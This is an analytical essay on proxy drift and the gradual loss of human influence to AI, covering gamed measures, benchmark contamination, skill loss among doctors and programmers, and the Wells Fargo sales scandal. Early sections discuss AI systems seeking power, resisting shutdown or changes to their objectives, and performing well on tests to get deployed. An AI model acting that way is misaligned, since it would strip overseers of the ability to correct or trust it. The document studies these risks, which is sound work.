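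Prosperity may hide the loss of human influence. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none remain for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Harm can begin even earlier, because people have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over. A country that limits its use of AI to protect human influence may also fall behind countries that don't.

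This argument explains why the forces that usually bring institutions back toward human needs would weaken, but it does not establish that they would disappear. It is conceptual, so it can't show how quickly human influence would fall or where the fall would stop. An agreement between rival states could relieve the competitive pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible. Their case for permanence depends on people wanting such an agreement only after they have lost the leverage to get it. Jedlička's examples of strikes and revolts count against a smooth, unopposed decline, but strikes would lose their leverage if employers no longer needed workers.

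In this account, disempowerment becomes permanent without AI that seeks power, but human institutions still seek it. Companies and governments that benefit from automation resist reform for ordinary human reasons, and AI makes them better at resisting it.

### What Christiano's later remark concedes

Christiano later gave drift itself a smaller role. In a discussion that followed Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021), a survey of research on making AI systems do what people want, a commenter argued that AI could become indispensable without causing a lasting problem, as long as people could still find and fix its faults. Christiano replied, in words quoted in a comment on his original essay, that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". By misaligned power-seeking, he meant AI systems gaining and keeping influence for purposes people did not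 intend.

Christiano also said he considered the catastrophic versions of the proxy problem a form of this risk. Without power-seeking, the proxy problem might still make AI less useful for tasks that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance. He called that a missed opportunity and compared it to failures of the education system. This is a large concession to the optimists, because a society could use badly chosen proxies for a long time and still be able to replace them.

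But an AI system that maximizes a proxy can have a reason to seek power even if it doesn't value influence for its own sake, because almost any score is easier to maximize if nobody can switch the system off or change its objective. The second part of Christiano's essay describes another route, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. Such systems would perform well on tests because good performance gets them deployed. If people then gave more influence to the systems that seemed most cooperative, they would be rewarding the appearance of cooperation.

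Christiano also thinks that people can suppress this behavior only while they understand the situation better than the systems do. Once the systems are more sophisticated than people, policing them has to be automated too, and automated police are subject to the same pressures.

His remark therefore doesn't fully settle the disagreement. If drift alone rarely prevents correction, much depends on whether systems trained on proxies come to resist changes to those proxies. Kulveit and colleagues would still expect a permanent loss without such resistance, but they need a further argument that people can lose so much leverage that no one could impose a clearly better proxy, even if no AI opposed it.

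### Low influence and lost influence

Two works from 2026 help to make claims about permanence more precise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence together with the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. They use one quantity, H, for the influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate quantity, Q, is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. If E is permanent loss and F is that process, then

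Q = P(not E | F), so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q.

A low H does not imply a low Q. A city where AI makes nearly all policing decisions has a low H, but its Q is high if the council can cancel the contract and trained officers are ready to take over. A city where officers still make half the decisions has a higher H, but its Q may be much lower if only the supplier can read the records or change the system and the council can't afford to leave.

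Sienicki and Sienicki also require a claim of permanence to be backed by evidence about why recovery would remain out of reach. It isn't enough to show that people haven't regained influence by a certain date, or that the estimate of Q is low, since that estimate describes uncertainty about the future. Clarke's account of farming doesn't meet this standard, though it shows that a society can stay stuck for a very long time. A group of AI systems that could defeat every later attempt at correction would come much closer. The framework can sort claims about permanence but not settle them, because it has no agreed way to measure H and because deciding which kinds of influence count as meaningful is partly a value judgment.

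A permanent loss can also vary in severity. The outcomes Clarke describes range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's that still falls short of what people could have achieved. He thinks Christiano had in mind a world better than the present one, in which human values are only one of many forces shaping the future.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that people can lose one level of control and keep another. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A police chief who no longer chooses patrol routes may still decide what the patrols are for. Control also depends on whose goals are at stake, so a government can remain in control of a system while the people it governs have lost it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it.

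The ability to change a system's goals matters most for reversing proxy drift. People who have that ability can replace a bad proxy even after handing over nearly every daily decision, while people who lack it may be stuck with the proxy even if they make many of those decisions themselves.

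## Whether gamed measures discredit themselves

Even people who can't change an institution's proxy can stop trusting it. A lender who learns that borrowers are gaming their credit scores can give those scores less weight. Once enough lenders do this, a higher score helps borrowers less, so they have less reason to chase it. If this happened reliably, proxy drift would limit itself without a scandal, a law or a reformer.

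*Muddled Information* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, models this mechanism by giving each person two traits. One is how they would act if nobody were judging them, and the other is their gaming ability, or how easily they can raise their score. As the rewards for a high score grow, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the trait its users care about. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) examines how much weight users should give to such a score.

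### How discounting limits gaming

A simplified version of their model shows both the strength and the limits of discounting. Let a person's score be

score = q + s × g,

where q is the person's quality, g is their gaming ability, and s is the effective stake, meaning how much a higher score is worth once users have decided how seriously to take it. Quality and gaming ability are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the score is therefore 1 + s², of which quality contributes 1, so the informative share is 1/(1 + s²).

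Users who understand this will discount the score by the same share. If the share is 0.5, this halves what people gain by gaming. If S is the raw stake, or what a higher score would be worth if everyone took it at face value, then

s = S/(1 + s²), which gives s(1 + s²) = S.

| Raw stake S | Effective stake s, with discounting | Informative share, with discounting | Informative share, without discounting |
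|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If users discount the score, gaming only doubles when the raw stake rises from 2 to 10. If a law forbids discounting, for example by tying a school's budget to its score through a fixed formula, gaming rises fivefold and the score becomes almost worthless. So the optimists are right that distrust limits gaming.

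Users are no longer fooled, but the measure does not regain its accuracy. They learn less from it than they did when the stakes were low, and its informative share keeps falling toward zero as the stakes rise. The discount also hurts people who never gamed the measure. At a raw stake of 10, an honest worker who is 10 points better than average gets credit for only 2 of those points.

In this model, making gaming easier has the same effect as raising the stakes. For example, an AI tool that cuts the effort of gaming to a tenth damages the score as much as a tenfold increase in the reward.

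The model also treats quality as fixed, which makes discounting look better than it is when people can improve. If the public believes only a fifth of any reported fall in crime, a police force that really prevents crime gets little credit. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that a user who wants to encourage higher performance as well as measure it may need to give the score more weight.

### How much distrust is best

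Users who discount a score exactly as much as the data justify still give it too much weight. At a raw stake of 1, they give the score a weight of 0.68, but Frankel and Kartik calculate that a weight of 0.59 would make their judgments more accurate. The average squared error is 1 if users ignore the score, 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. Giving the score slightly less weight than the data justify adds little error for a given amount of gaming, and it reduces gaming enough to make the score more informative.

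This is hard to sustain, because once gaming has fallen, the data justify a weight of 0.74 and users are tempted to raise the weight they give the score. A dominant search engine might be able to resist, but a single bank among many can't, because underusing credit scores would put it at a disadvantage without changing how borrowers behave. Competing users therefore end up at 0.68 unless a law or an agreement restrains them all. New users can also make the score less informative. If landlords start checking credit scores, for example, borrowers have more to gain by raising them, and lenders may learn less from the same score.

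Even the 0.68 figure holds only if users settle on a stable weight. Suppose that the raw stake is 10 and that each year users give the score the weight that the previous year's data justified. In the first year they trust it fully, people game it heavily, and only 1 percent of its variance reflects quality. The next year users almost ignore it, gaming nearly stops, and 99 percent of its variance reflects quality. Users then trust it again, and the cycle repeats. They can escape the cycle by adjusting the weight gradually or by remembering why they stopped trusting the score. But they can also come to trust a discredited measure again because people have stopped gaming it.

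### When gaming is informative

The argument so far assumes that gaming ability is irrelevant to what users want to know, which isn't always true. A student who prepares hard for an entrance exam may also work hard at university. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes test, which is consistent with richer students getting more test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at college.

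Frankel and Kartik allow for this possibility. At a raw stake of 1, their advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what users want to predict, so that users should rely on the score more than they would if left to themselves. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, also derive conditions under which gaming helps sort candidates. Evidence of gaming alone therefore does not show that a measure has failed. But the Brazilian result concerns how well a test predicts success, and a test can do that even if preparing for it teaches students little and favors those who can afford the preparation.

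### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The labor market offers a direct test of whether users discount a measure when AI makes it easy to game. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, which includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18, and marked down proposals that workers had copied from their own earlier ones.

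Before ChatGPT, employers valued a well-written proposal as a proxy for a worker's ability. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job by as much as cutting their price by $25.67. In applications from after March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85.

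That comparison understates how far employers' trust fell, because the scores had also become more spread out. Dividing the estimated effect of one extra point by that of one dollar values a point at about $9.20 before ChatGPT and $3.30 afterward, a fall of almost two thirds. Employers couldn't see who had used the website's own AI writing tool, so they apparently didn't need to catch individual workers to discount everyone's proposals, which supports the optimists.

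But the discount didn't stop the gaming or restore the lost information. The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, while the average time workers spent on an application fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes. Once a tailored proposal takes almost no effort to write, even a small reward makes it worthwhile. In the later period, hired workers' proposals no longer predicted whether they would complete the job successfully.

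This result shows a danger the simple model leaves out. In that model, gaming does no harm if everyone is equally good at it, because users can subtract the same amount from every score, so a tool that gave everyone the same gaming ability should make the score more informative. But tailored proposals had been informative because they took effort, and Galdin and Silbert argue that more able workers found them easier to write. AI made tailoring easy for everyone, which removed the difference employers had relied on.

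To estimate how this loss could affect hiring, they modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without any informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These figures assume a complete loss of the signal and do not measure actual hiring after ChatGPT. Employers had little else to judge by, because workers' reputations and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

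The simulation also gives a reason to doubt that employers, who are best placed to replace a proxy that has lost its value, would hurry to do so. They hired less able workers but paid lower wages, and ended up very slightly better off. Workers as a group lost about 4 percent of their surplus, which is what they gained from the market after their costs.

### When users keep relying on a gamed score

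Discounting a measure restrains gaming only if the people who hand out the rewards know about the gaming, want an accurate measure, and are free to act on their doubts.

Users need a rough idea of how much gaming goes on, though they don't have to identify every cheat. At a raw stake of 2, users who take the score at face value make an average squared error of 4, compared with 1 for users who ignore it. They can learn that they would do better to ignore the score only by seeing quality in some other way. An employer who hires someone on Freelancer.com to build a website eventually finds out whether the website works, but a resident who reads that crime has fallen may never find out whether it has unless someone runs a victim survey.

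Some users of a score benefit when it is inflated. Education officials who can take credit for rising school test scores have little reason to ask how much of the rise is real. In such cases the official who could discount the score is also judged by it, and the people it misleads, such as parents, may have no say over the rewards tied to it.

Other users have no choice, such as a civil servant who must apply a funding formula that she knows schools are gaming. A college's leaders may distrust a ranking but keep chasing it because applicants read it. Widespread cynicism about a proxy is poor evidence that it is losing influence, because the reward for gaming it can stay the same even when almost everyone involved thinks it is bad.

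### Replacing one flawed measure with another

Users can also abandon a discredited measure, but this helps only if they have something better. AI developers faced this problem in 2026 with benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified contained 500 problems from real software projects. A model received the code and a description of the problem, wrote a fix, and passed if the fix satisfied tests it couldn't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experienced engineers had filtered out faulty problems from an earlier version.

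OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two faults that had survived or developed since. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes for lacking details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that could not solve the flawed problems would score at most about 84 percent on the full set of 500. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

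The other fault was that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores. The problems came from public code that developers commonly use as training data, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Developers can train on the answers by accident, so this may not have been deliberate gaming, but it had the same effect on the measure. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. In February 2026 it stopped reporting them and recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

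This was a real correction, and OpenAI made it even though it was one of the companies being scored. But its incentives were mixed. It had started with problems its model failed, where it was most likely to find faults that held scores down, and progress on the benchmark had already slowed. The research organization Epoch AI also rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation on July 8 and called on others to build new benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of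 past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Outsiders had raised doubts much earlier. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI's February announcement. In the discussion, someone who had audited the whole set reported that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable and that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied when told. OpenAI had correctly found in February that SWE-bench Pro suffered less from memorized answers, but its check could not establish that the tests were sound.

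*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "proxy treadmill" for the wider pattern, in which people replace or repair a gamed proxy and others then learn to game the new one. The paper finds similar failures in fields as different as economics and ecology, and argues that the risk is inherent in any system that pursues a goal through an imperfect proxy. On this view, we should expect people to learn to game each new measure, and a society can keep pursuing its original goals only if it produces sound replacements at least as fast as people learn to game them.

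The SWE-bench episode only partly fits this pattern, because many of SWE-bench Pro's faults came from poor construction rather than gaming. It does show how much work it can take to discredit a measure. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in OpenAI's first audit, and another team checked every fault they reported. Software is also a favorable case for this kind of checking, since an engineer can read a failed test and work out why it failed.

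## Whether people can still recognize a failed measure

The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified relied on their knowledge of programming to see that some of its tests were faulty, which they could not have learned from the benchmark scores. Someone who knows a field only through its measures has nothing to compare those measures with, so recognizing a failed measure takes expertise gained independently of them.

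In colonoscopy, for example, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Health systems judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one, because doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. But a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise the rate, so a doctor could stop looking carefully after finding one. A doctor could also raise the rate by finding more tiny growths that would rarely have become dangerous. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) notes that some critics think AI systems that mark growths on the screen mainly help doctors find these tiny growths.

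An experienced doctor might watch a colleague with excellent performance figures and sense that the care is poor. That judgment comes from examining thousands of patients and learning what happened to them. A doctor who had only responded to marks on a screen might see nothing wrong.

A group can lose this kind of judgment because its members stop practicing or because newcomers never learn it. Members can also keep the judgment but lose the confidence to overrule a system they think is wrong. The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Practice may restore a rusty skill fairly quickly, but people who never learned need someone to teach them, and people who are afraid to object need protection from blame.

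### Operators who only watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these problems in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. He will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Yet he takes over only when something unusual has happened, which is when he needs more skill than average.

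Knowledge of how the plant behaves has a similar weakness. Bainbridge argued that people develop it only by using it and seeing the results, and that they can understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practice. The first operators of automated plants had previously run them by hand. She reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

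Even a highly motivated person can also closely watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it made better decisions than a human, the operator has no obvious standard for rejecting one of those decisions.

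Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. If a controller keeps a leaking tank at the right temperature by adding more and more heat, the temperature looks fine until the heater reaches its limit. Similarly, an AI system that holds a hospital's waiting times steady could hide a growing shortage of nurses until it runs out of ways to compensate.

She argued mostly from the psychology of skill and attention, and did not measure how much operators forgot. Later research on pilots partly supports her. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position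 without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

These skills matter most for spotting a bad measure, since a pilot who can't recognize a failed instrument will trust a false reading. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the cognitive tasks. But this was a correlation in a small group, so mind-wandering may not have been the cause. Casner and colleagues also had no record of how well the pilots had performed before they flew automated aircraft.

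### What happened to detection without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study used only examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

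The detection rate in these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). In examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, which was also below what the doctors had achieved on their own a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at the later period would have concluded that AI raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

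The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The centers with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been due to luck.

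It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. The adenoma detection rate is itself a proxy for cancer prevention, so a fall in the rate doesn't prove an equal loss in prevention.

Pedersen and colleagues tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Six experienced and seven less experienced doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, so the figures below can be compared within a row but not between the two countries.

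| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any lapse in attention may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

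But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. AI didn't improve their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

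Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a single center in Japan for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over that time could have masked some deskilling here too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

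The evidence that AI quickly and permanently weakens experienced doctors' skills is thin. It is more plausible that they pay less attention when they expect a machine to help. Budzyń and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI for colonoscopy, and detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. If reduced attention is the cause, the doctors still have the skill, and an institution can restore their performance by changing how they work.

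### People who learn with AI from the start

Newcomers are a more serious concern, because they may have no skill to recover. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 people who regularly programmed in Python. The AI company Anthropic supported the trial. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

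Anthropic reports that the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the group without AI scored 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by type of question, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

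Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had AI write everything averaged 39 percent, and four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their mistakes averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent, and two who had AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so more capable or curious people may have chosen the approaches with higher scores.

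Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a similar pattern among 54 computer science students who built a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they still had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

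Students who knew more about programming at the start wrote more accurate programs with the chatbot, but with the agent, novices' programs were as accurate as experts'. The novices understood their programs less well, so a teacher or employer who looked only at the finished programs could no longer tell who would notice a fault.

Both experiments measured what people learned or understood after a single session, so they can't show what years of such training would do. Someone who needed to master a library for work would probably go back to it. Medicine has the same gap in its evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their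 field.

A failure to train newcomers could also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose careers last 40 years, people join and retire at a steady rate, and from today every newcomer trains only with AI. Three quarters of the profession will have learned without AI after 10 years, a quarter after 30, and nobody after 40. The profession could therefore pass every test of its ability to spot errors for a decade while losing the people who can spot them. Some economists have modeled how a whole society's knowledge might collapse in a similar way.

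### Seeing a fault and saying so

Even someone who recognizes a failure may keep quiet. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist who also commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a doctor who wrongly overrules AI may have to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel less risky.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability p that the AI is wrong. If she overrules it and it was right, she suffers blame B. If she follows it and it was wrong, she suffers blame b. A doctor who wants only to minimize her expected blame will overrule the AI when

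(1 − p)B < pb, which means p > B/(B + b).

If a doctor would be blamed equally for wrongly overruling the AI and for wrongly accepting its answer, she will overrule it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, she has to be more than 80 percent sure that it is wrong. At 70 percent she will say nothing, even if her suspicions are usually well founded. Someone reviewing the records would then see that she agreed with the AI and might conclude that it was working well.

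Bainbridge thought that skill also gave operators confidence, because they knew they could take over if they had to. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present.

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 89.8 percent of surveyed software developers said they always or often verified code written by AI, but 64.2 percent named reduced understanding of that code as a problem, and the same share named loss of skill. One developer who had built a project with unfamiliar technology could check what the project did but not its underlying code. That kind of check is enough to catch a visible failure, but not a program that passes its tests for the wrong reasons.

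Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when they used AI. They also reported almost no change in finding and fixing bugs. Their ability to find bugs may be unaffected, but people often don't know about the errors they have missed, so their reports can't settle the question.

### When AI makes people better

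Professional Go players are the best evidence for the opposite view. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and programs far better than any human soon became widely available. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

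A program judged the moves, so players could score well partly by memorizing what programs recommend. But the increase in good new moves suggests they had also become more willing to question tradition. AI had helped people see that some of their old rules for judging a position were wrong, which is very close to recognizing a failed proxy.

A failed measure is unusually easy to recognize in Go. Everyone agrees on who has won, and players find out within hours. They also have to play their matches without help, so a professional who relied entirely on a program to think for them would soon start losing. By contrast, a hospital manager may wait years to learn whether better figures meant better care, and may never have to manage without the system that produces those figures.

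AI can also help people notice things they would otherwise miss. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in more patients while they used it. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points where US veterans' hospitals adopted similar systems, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The extra findings are a benefit if they matter to patients. But both results measure the doctor and the AI together, so they can't show whether the doctor would notice if the AI began to miss a dangerous kind of growth.

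### Rebuilding expertise that has gone

A society that loses the ability to judge a measure may be able to regain it. How hard this is depends on how much of the expertise people wrote down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon requires judgment that documents and computer programs don't fully capture. Designers gain this judgment by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs perform in tests.

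One piece of evidence is that the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to build an atomic bomb than the United States had, even though both could draw on American work. The Soviet Union, which had detailed information from spies, took about four years, and Britain, which had scientists who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, took about five. The wartime American project took about three. Both countries had fewer resources, which explains some of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, a later generation would have to partly reinvent them. It could do so, and knowing that the task was possible would help, but it couldn't just follow the old instructions.

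The United States learned something similar from Fogbank, a classified material used in its W76 nuclear warheads. Production ended in 1989, but the government needed more when it began a program to extend the warheads' life around 2000. In a 2009 report on that program, the Government Accountability Office found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and tried to recreate the old process, but at first the product was not good enough. Solving these problems cost about $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by roughly a year.

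The Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later explained the failure. One of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they believed they were doing would have left it out.

Production resumed in 2008, about eight years after the program began and nearly two decades after the old plant stopped. The engineers succeeded because some records had survived, people still knew chemistry, and the government kept paying. They could also tell good Fogbank from bad, so they knew their first attempts had failed.

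This last advantage may be missing when people can no longer judge a proxy. If nobody remembers what good care looks like apart from the figures, a hospital has no standard for testing its attempts to recover. Keeping a few clinicians who practice without AI, and following patients long enough to learn what happened to them, would preserve such a standard and cost far less than rediscovering one.

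### A test of error detection

Studies mostly measure what people produce with AI, what experienced people can do without it, or what people learn in an hour. The disagreement depends on whether people who have trained entirely with AI can detect its mistakes, and nobody seems to have tested this over a full course of professional training.

In a good test, researchers would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, perhaps for several years, and then have both groups review the same cases. Some cases would contain faults that the usual measures did not show, such as a hospital ward that met its waiting-time target by moving patients to another queue. The trainees would work both alone and with an AI system that sometimes endorsed the faulty cases. They would have to say what was wrong, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as faults found, so that no one could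 score perfectly by objecting to everything.

It would help to run part of the test under realistic pressure, by making reviewers justify any disagreement to a supervisor. Researchers could then compare what reviewers thought privately with what they reported. If reviewers spotted the faults but stayed silent, more training would do little good. Faults that the AI's developers had not anticipated would be especially valuable because, as Bainbridge pointed out, simulators can't prepare people for failures nobody has thought of. Institutions could later use shorter versions of the test as practice drills.

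If trainees who had always used AI found hidden faults as often as the others, or learned to do so after a few months of unaided practice, the optimists would have good reason to expect people to keep recognizing failed measures. It would be worrying if these trainees matched the others on ordinary work but missed the faults and did not improve with practice. Their employers would see no difference in output until one of those faults mattered.

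## Reversal after scandal: Wells Fargo and Mid Staffordshire

An institution may keep a failed measure long after its own staff see that it has failed. At the American bank Wells Fargo and at Stafford Hospital in England, employees saw that targets were doing harm and told their managers. The managers changed course only after journalists or bereaved families made the harm public and an outside authority stepped in. Optimists about proxy drift count on corrections like these, so it matters how long they took and how much of the old system remained afterward.

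### From sales goals to fake accounts

Wells Fargo made money from customers who used several of its products, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. It tracked its success at "cross-selling" by counting the products each household held. The count was only a proxy, since an unused account costs the bank money. A leading 2006 initiative, "Going for Gr-Eight", aimed to double the count to eight, according to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is the bank's federal regulator.

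Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how senior managers set sales goals that rose almost every year and passed them down through the regions to individual bankers. Insiders called these "50/50 plans" because the managers expected only half the regions to meet them. In some areas managers phoned their staff several times a day to ask about sales. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But when investigators asked employees why they had broken the rules, they mostly blamed the pressure to sell and rarely mentioned bonuses.

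Earlier gaming also raised later goals, because each year's goal started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that insiders called "junk". Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers want only 800, and its goal rises by 5 percent to 1,050. If customers still want only 800, the branch has to sell 250 unwanted products instead of 200, an increase of 25 percent.

Some Wells Fargo bankers met their goals by opening accounts without asking the customer. Others opened accounts for family members. One branch manager had a husband with 21 accounts and a teenage daughter with 24.

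The bank did check quality, by measuring the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. It later tied this share to pay, and employees gamed it too, for example by moving a customer's money into an account the customer didn't know about. Consultants identified about 1.5 million accounts that employees may have opened and funded this way. Some employees also entered false phone numbers so that the bank's survey callers couldn't reach customers who might give a low score. Christiano feared that repairs made by AI would become new proxies, and the same thing happened here without AI.

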